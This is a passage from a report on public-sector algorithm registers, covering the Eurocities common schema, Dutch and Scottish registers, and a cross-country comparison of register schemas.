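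This is the best evidence for Floridi's last step, but it supports a somewhat different claim. Writing the entry seems to change behaviour, and an internal inventory might have the same effect. Publication may make officials take the writing more seriously, as some interviewees thought. But the interviewees were describing their own organisations or saying what they expected, and twenty interviews cannot show how often an official changed or dropped a system because of a register.

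Coverage has improved since the study. In June 2026 the national register held 1,450 descriptions, and about half of the 342 municipalities, probably more, had published at least one. The differences between cities are still too large to be explained by software use alone. Utrecht had 45 entries and Breda had 2. Rights assessments are still rare, at least in Amsterdam, where only three of the 61 entries in April, again about 5%, named the Dutch government's human rights assessment for algorithms.

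### Voluntary and compulsory registration

Most of these gaps arose because authorities could choose what to list. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 70 central government organisations, which said they were using or had used a total of 433 AI systems. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024), only 5% of those systems were in the national register. (Nieuwenhuizen's separate 5% figure concerns the contents of published entries.) Not every system had to be registered, and 167 were still experimental, but many others were also missing.

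Bits of Freedom wants registration to be mandatory. *AVG Onderzoek* (Bagchi, 2025) examined how the ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, complied with data protection law when using algorithms. When Bits of Freedom sent all ten a records request, only Nijmegen met the legal deadline of four weeks, according to the group's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025). Not every requester could therefore count on an answer as quick as the one Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports in 2023, which makes a reliable register more valuable.

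In a letter to parliament of 9 September 2025, Dutch state secretary van Marum wrote that the time was not right for a legal duty to register algorithms (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Instead, the government would develop its guidance on algorithms into a standard that auditors could check against, and the central government's audit service would test how complete and accurate the register was. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. In a later letter, van Marum said the ministry was exploring whether to make human rights assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm, and promised parliament an answer before the end of 2026.

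There is a decent case for waiting to make registration mandatory, since a duty to register would not by itself have corrected the Smart Check entry, which existed but was wrong. Van Marum similarly argued that complete and correct registration depends on solid oversight. But an auditor can more easily find missing systems when the law defines which ones must be registered.

The EU AI Act will make some registration compulsory through a public database of high-risk AI systems. In 2026, Peljto and colleagues still described this database as a future one. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, so residents will not see the policing systems that worried Cath and Jansen even when these are registered. The Act's definition of AI may also exclude some simple rule-based programs. Amsterdam's automatic benefit award runs on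 a decision tree, and if that falls outside the definition, residents will depend on the voluntary register to learn about it.

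## How Eurocities turned the two registers into a common schema

Comparing the eight entries of 2020 meant opening and reading eight web pages. With a data schema, a computer can do much of that work. A schema is a fixed list of fields, each with a name, a type (such as text or date), a description of what belongs in it, and a mark showing whether an authority must fill it in. If Sofia and Rotterdam both keep records with a field called "training_data", a journalist can load the two files and go straight to that column.

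The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers already shared some structure, but it came from the predefined "metadata models" in Saidot's product, which Modjeska describes. Eurocities released its schema for free as CSV, Excel and JSON files, so a city can fill in a spreadsheet by hand or hire any developer to build on the format. The schema doesn't provide a website or staff to keep the records up to date.

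### Who made the schema

Eurocities developed the common schema through its Digital Forum Lab, which takes a good practice from one city and turns it into something other cities can reuse. Seven members took part: Barcelona, Bologna, the Brussels Capital Region, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia. The nine cities in the title of Eurocities' press release of 19 January 2023, *Nine cities set standards for the transparent use of Artificial Intelligence*, are these seven plus Amsterdam and Helsinki, whose registers served as the example. An outside data expert tested the content with specialists from the cities.

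The Lab's slides from March 2023, Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023), set out the method in six steps:

1. Decide what the register is for.
2. Work out which functions it needs for those goals.
3. Work out what information those functions need.
4. Write the information needs into a draft schema.
5. Validate the draft as a common minimum.
6. Meet regularly to discuss how cities are putting it into practice.

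If one goal is to help residents challenge a decision, for example, the register has to direct them to the right office, and each record needs a field for the objection procedure. The cities set priorities between steps, which kept the list from growing with every request. The timetable ran from September to December 2022 and included local pilots, drop-in meetings every two weeks, a session by Rotterdam on preventing bias and one by Amsterdam on working with registers. The slides don't give the results of the pilots.

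Starting with goals made sense because people who worked with Dutch registers complained that nobody had settled what the registers were for. But according to Eurocities' *How does your city use and manage your digital data?* (2023), some of the seven cities cared more about data transparency and others about citizen participation. A common minimum that serves both aims has to include more information, and officials in Brussels were already worried about overloading readers.

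Lodewijk Noordzij, the Eurocities adviser who presented the slides, said that agreeing on what to disclose was "basically only the first step" (Wray, 2023, *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*). He thought the schema would also help cities decide which algorithms to deal with first, how to keep records current and what to put in supplier contracts. The contracts matter because a city can't describe an algorithm's training data if the supplier won't discuss it.

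### What the schema kept

The slides define a register almost word for word as the 2020 white paper did, but replace "an algorithm" with "algorithmic applications in public organizations". The schema has six groups of fields, and most of the headings in Helsinki's parking-chatbot entry clearly fit into one of them.

| Heading in the Helsinki entry | Group in the Eurocities schema | Matching fields |
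| --- | --- | --- |
| Overview | Basic information and use case | Name, short description, goals, impact |
| Contact information | Basic information | Responsible organisation, department, contact email |
| Datasets | Data | Source data, training data |
| Data processing | Algorithm, with performance under oversight | Type of algorithm, methods and models, performance monitoring |
| Non-discrimination | Data, in part | Data bias |
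| Human oversight | Oversight | Human intervention |
| Risk management | Use case, with remedies under oversight | Risks, risk category, objection procedure |
| No heading | Algorithm | Considered alternatives |
| No heading | Metadata | Information about the record itself |

The non-discrimination heading fits the common schema worst. Helsinki used it for the chatbot's limits with languages and spelling, which are problems of access that can exist even when the data are unbiased. A civil servant could still mention them under impact or risks, but no field in the slides is specifically for them.

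The Eurocities schema adds a field for the alternatives a city considered. This partly addresses Cath and Jansen's complaint that registers come too late for a debate about whether a city needs a system, because residents would at least learn from an honest answer what else the city could have done.

### What version 0.3.1 added

Peljto and colleagues examined version 0.3.1, which the slides link to, and found it more ambitious than the Dutch national standard, mainly because of how it handles data. It has a required field for training data, from which a model learns, separate from source data, which the system uses once it is running. Helsinki's parking entry, by contrast, lists both the sample questions that trained the chatbot and the map data it looks things up in under "Datasets".

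Amsterdam's Smart Check shows why the separation is useful. Cases marked for investigation made up a far higher share of its training data than of the cases staff handled in normal work. A reader who saw both shares in adjacent fields could have asked whether the model would flag too many people.

The schema also has an optional field for bias in the data and how the city compensates for it. It seems this field should be required for models that select people for investigation. Even a conscientious answer could mislead, because the field covers the data and not the results. Before the Smart Check pilot, Amsterdam could truthfully have written that it had corrected most of the bias between nationalities, and the pilot would still have proved the entry wrong.

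Under oversight, a city must describe how it monitors performance, how staff can intervene and how people can object. It must also state whether the system's use is descriptive, diagnostic, predictive or prescriptive. These terms roughly mean reporting what happened, explaining why, estimating what will happen and recommending what to do. Amsterdam's holiday-rental model would count as predictive, since it estimated a probability and left the decision to staff. The claims procedure for Helsinki's parking chatbot would have gone in the separate field for objections.

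A record can also show which of seven stages a system has reached, from planned to retired. A city can therefore list a system before building it, when public criticism might still change the plan, and can keep the record after switching the system off. Amsterdam's distancing monitor, for example, could have stayed on the register's homepage, marked as retired. But a city can still wait until a system is running before listing it.

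The schema solves only part of the comparison problem that the two original registers had. According to Peljto and colleagues, every field takes free text, with no structured parts. A program can check that a record contains something under "risk category", but one city may write "high", another "limited" and a third a paragraph about its own scale. A program can also count the records with an empty objection field, but someone has to read the answers to find out how many of the systems let people object before the decision takes effect.

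"Required" also means little here, since no city has to use the schema and nobody checks the records of those that do. Peljto and colleagues also note the lack of a field for linking to a model card or to a datasheet, which describes a dataset's origin and contents. The entry could then stay short for residents, while specialists could follow the link to the technical document.

### The Dutch format in between

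Eurocities says the schema is based on the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, and the definition and headings support that. The files suggest that it also drew on a Dutch project called Algoritmeregister. The download links in the March 2023 slides lead to that project's domain, and the code-sharing site GitHub labels the repository for Eurocities' project website a fork (a copy linked to the original) of the Dutch project's website.

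The Dutch format is also older. In July 2021, about a year before the seven cities started, a user of Algoritmeregister's issue tracker raised questions about its organisation and department fields. The format came from the consortium Publieke controle op algoritmes (public control of algorithms), and the Dutch national register used it when it opened on 21 December 2022. In the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's letter to parliament that day, *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (2022), state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen said the consortium's sources included the Netherlands Court of Audit's assessment framework, several impact assessment methods and existing registers, among them Amsterdam's. The consortium also tested the format in sessions with a wide range of authorities.

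Amsterdam's register thus probably influenced the Eurocities schema both as a direct example for the cities and through the consortium. The audit framework and the impact assessments may explain some fields that had no heading in 2020, though the letter doesn't trace individual fields. The format could have spread through people as well as files, since the City of Rotterdam records in an evaluation of its algorithm governance that it belonged to both groups.

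The two projects share only some code. Eurocities copied the Dutch project's website and relied on its domain for the schema files. The ministry keeps the program that runs the national register in a separate repository, and the Eurocities standard has no equivalent software because it is a list of fields. Readers cannot tell from the copied website how much the seven cities rewrote those fields.

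The Eurocities standard has also been linked to a British one. AOC, a Catalan public body, describes it as based on the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which the UK government published in November 2021, according to its *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021). The shared name makes some influence likely. So does a long phrase that appears both in the British government's description of its standard and in *Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, a description of the Eurocities schema by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB. These similarities are evidence of borrowed wording, while the Dutch links concern the files themselves.

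The Dutch government has since moved to another format. As Peljto and colleagues point out, its current publication standard has a single free-text field for data and no separate one for training data. Amsterdam helped inspire the Eurocities schema but now publishes in the national register, which lacks the schema's most useful distinction.

### Scotland took the software

Scotland followed the 2020 model more directly by using the same company, Saidot. The government built the Scottish AI Register with Saidot, and it opened in March 2023, according to Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches*. Peljto and colleagues note that it runs on the platform Amsterdam and Helsinki used and has no published schema of its own. Scotland got a working site where the public could ask questions about each project, but it also became dependent on one supplier, which the Eurocities files avoid.

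The early entries included systems that did not exist yet. The Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which works in Scotland's children's hearings system, described three ideas it was exploring: scheduling hearings, answering participants' questions online and supporting the decisions made in a hearing. Only the last would directly affect what happens to a child, and people could see it while it was still an idea. Another early participant, Connecting You Now, was working on better access to public services for disabled people. Its product manager said that the risk section had made the team think hard about biased data and models that don't work as intended. The comment comes from a launch announcement, but it resembles the disciplining effect that Nieuwenhuizen found among Dutch civil servants.

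Scotland also went further than Eurocities could, because a network of cities can't require its members to register their algorithms. Registration in Scotland was voluntary at first, but in 2024 the government announced that it would become compulsory, starting with its own departments, as MFMac's *Scotland’s mandatory public sector AI register* (2024) reports. The Scottish Government's *New AI strategy for Scotland update*, on the 2026 to 2031 strategy, states that use of the register "remains mandated for the public sector".

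### Which cities have used the schema

When the schema came out, Eurocities wrote that all the cities involved would soon publish registers. Tanguy De Lestre, the innovation officer for the Brussels region, was less certain, telling Wray the same day, "It might be an algorithm register, it might be something else." The Brussels administration used little AI and had not begun to build a register. But De Lestre expected the region's data officer to use the standard, and the roadmap of FARI, an AI institute founded by the region and two universities, included exploring a register for the whole region.

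Barcelona had the firmest plan. In *A transparent and ethical municipal register for algorithms to improve public services* (2023), Barcelona City Council promised that the model would come into operation that year and let people look up training data, the legal framework and human supervision. The city intended to start with the systems that had the greatest impact, and it counted residents' perceptions as part of impact. Paula Boet Serrano, who managed its digital rights projects, gave the example of a language tool that supports social workers. She thought its actual impact was low because it did not deal with residents directly, but the city wanted to explain it because people might reasonably worry about software in social services. AOC lists Barcelona's registration model as following the Eurocities standard. These sources show that the city adopted the design, but not that it opened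 the register on time.

Rotterdam had a register, but its evaluation describes it as still developing and says the quality of the fields needed to improve. It doesn't say whether those fields followed the Eurocities schema. *Smart City Strategie der Stadt Mannheim* promises data ethics principles that include transparency about algorithmic systems, but this falls short of a register. It is unclear whether Bologna, Eindhoven or Sofia ever published records in the Eurocities format.

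The schema soon attracted outside interest. Weeke (2023) called the Eurocities work a "Metastandard" for European cities in *Transparente digitale Verwaltung*, a study of whether Germany could introduce an AI register. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights invited other cities to adopt the schema and gave a Barcelona official as the contact. In June 2024, Eurocities' *A people centred digital transformation* still presented the schema as an achievement of the network.

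The schema seems to have changed little, if at all. Peljto and colleagues were still analysing version 0.3.1 in June 2026, more than three years after the slides linked to it. By software convention, a version number below 1 means the makers don't yet consider the product finished. *Algorithmic Transparency Standard*, an entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of civic technology, listed the project as active in July 2026, but that doesn't show that any city was using it.

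### Schemas elsewhere

Registers in other countries have not settled on a common format either. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, assembled 8,368 records covering 72 countries and reduced the schemas to 23 comparable fields. They scored each pair of schemas by dividing the number of fields that both had by the number that at least one had, so 1 means the same fields and 0 means none in common. The average score was 0.53.

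They then tested whether registers launched around the same time were more alike, as one might expect if governments were picking up a shared model. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the other pairs averaged 0.504. When they shuffled the launch years among the registers at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time (p = 0.184), so they found no significant convergence.

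Das and Guha excluded city registers, so their study doesn't measure whether the Eurocities schema brought its members' registers closer together. Launch dates are also only indirect evidence of copying. The study is better evidence that separate formats make it harder to match records across registers. To find systems listed in both a national and an international register, Das and Guha had to generate 490 possible matches and check them by hand, which left 81. The Dutch national register had 1,507 records and a European repository had 168 for the Netherlands, but they could confirm only nine systems in both. Some of that low overlap must come from differences in intended coverage, and some from missed matches.

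A longer schema did not reliably produce more information. The United States inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies filled in only 54.9% of the fields that applied. Argentina's inventory had five fields, all of them filled in. The American inventory was also the only one with a field for appeals, which agencies often left blank. Das and Guha recommend a small, clearly defined core, such as the responsible organisation and the date of the last update, with separate modules for subjects like risk, data use and appeals. The Eurocities schema also separates required from optional fields, but it requires information on training data and objection procedures. Both are worth requiring, though a city that buys its software may not be able to describe the training data unless the contract obliges the supplier to provide that information.
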